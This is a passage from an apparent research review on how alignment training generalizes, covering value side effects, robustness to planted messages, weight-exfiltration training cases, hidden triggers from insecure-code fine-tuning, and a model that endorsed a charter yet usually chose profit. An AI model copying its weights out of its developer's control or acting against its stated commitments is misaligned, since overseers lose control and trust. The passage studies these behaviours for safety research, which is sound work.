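If training on honesty raises the rate for fairness from 0.6 to 0.8, $G$ is 0.5, because half of the remaining gap has closed. If the rate instead falls to 0.3, $G$ is −0.5.

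The team tried to predict $G$ before training. Their most successful method had the untrained model process responses that supported a value and responses that opposed it, then took the average difference in internal activity. When two values had similar differences, training on one tended to increase the other. The rank correlation between this similarity and $G$ was 0.45 across the DPO models and a second set trained by supervised fine-tuning. The correlation was only 0.05 when similarity was measured between written descriptions of the values.

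A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks, so most of the side effects remain unpredicted. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty. This limits any method based on similarity to a correlation of about 0.89.

Each model learned one value without a directive in its prompt, so the study did not test whether models obey new directives. But it gives another reason to be careful with the earlier classification of directives by novelty, which relied on what they mean to a human reader.

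The similarity of values' internal representations also helped predict robustness. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values. Models trained on sets with more similar representations were more likely to keep to their values after a planted message that violated them, with a correlation of 0.43. The similarity of the values' descriptions had no significant relationship with robustness.

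### The argument for broader alignment training

A 2026 essay, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, argues that developers should train models directly on high-stakes decisions instead of hoping that good behavior in ordinary conversations will extend to them. In one suggested case, a persuasive user wants the model to copy its weights outside its developer's control. The essay recommends training on more kinds of decisions and presenting each kind in more contexts.

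It explains distribution shift using a system that learns to recognize forks. If the system has trained on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is like a lake on an island, a gap with training data on most sides. If it has trained on forks with three to five tines, a six-tined fork is in a bay, familiar in most respects but outside the training range in one. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below is far out at sea. It proposes filling the lakes and bays by including a small proportion of deliberately difficult cases in training.

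Varying the context has the best experimental support. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used varied prompts, which reduced unwanted behavior under new kinds of prompt. Kutasov and colleagues added unneeded tool definitions and more complicated system prompts to their harmlessness training. Scores on the agent tests then improved faster, although none of the training tasks required an agent.

Adding the right kind of decision to the training data is less reliable by itself. Training on dilemmas almost identical to the test had little effect until the responses contained better reasoning. The advice conversations then matched that result with far less data, even though they would be farther from the test in the island picture. The cheese experiment is a more basic problem for the picture, because the same training data led different models to generalize differently, so the shape of the island depends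 partly on what a model learned earlier.

The essay also warns against training a model to state goals that conflict with the rest of its training. It compares this to lying to a capable reasoner, which might eventually notice the conflict and reject the stated goals. In the trading experiment, a model endorsed the charter but usually chose profit. This is a simpler version of the problem, and it doesn't show a model reasoning its way out of a goal. The essay accepts that broader training would not solve alignment on its own and might give false confidence.

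### Model size and pretraining data

None of these studies separates the effect of model size from that of pretraining data. In the trading task, the charter documents improved compliance with undemonstrated clauses by 34 points in GLM-4.5-Air and 11 points in the smaller Gemma 3 27B, but these models also differ in data and architecture. Midtraining on at most 50 million tokens had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, while the larger models received up to a billion tokens.

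Newer or larger models are not always safer from hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the same insecure code, which users had requested for teaching purposes. When test questions mentioned a class in similar words, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3%. OpenAI has not published the pretraining data for either model, so outsiders can't trace the cause of the difference.

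Agreement between models is also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that Olmo and Qwen models represented relationships between values very similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84 across models and training methods. The similarity could reflect a structure that any capable model would learn, or it could come from overlapping pretraining text. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare models of several sizes pretrained on the same text, and models of one size pretrained on different text, all with identical fine-tuning.
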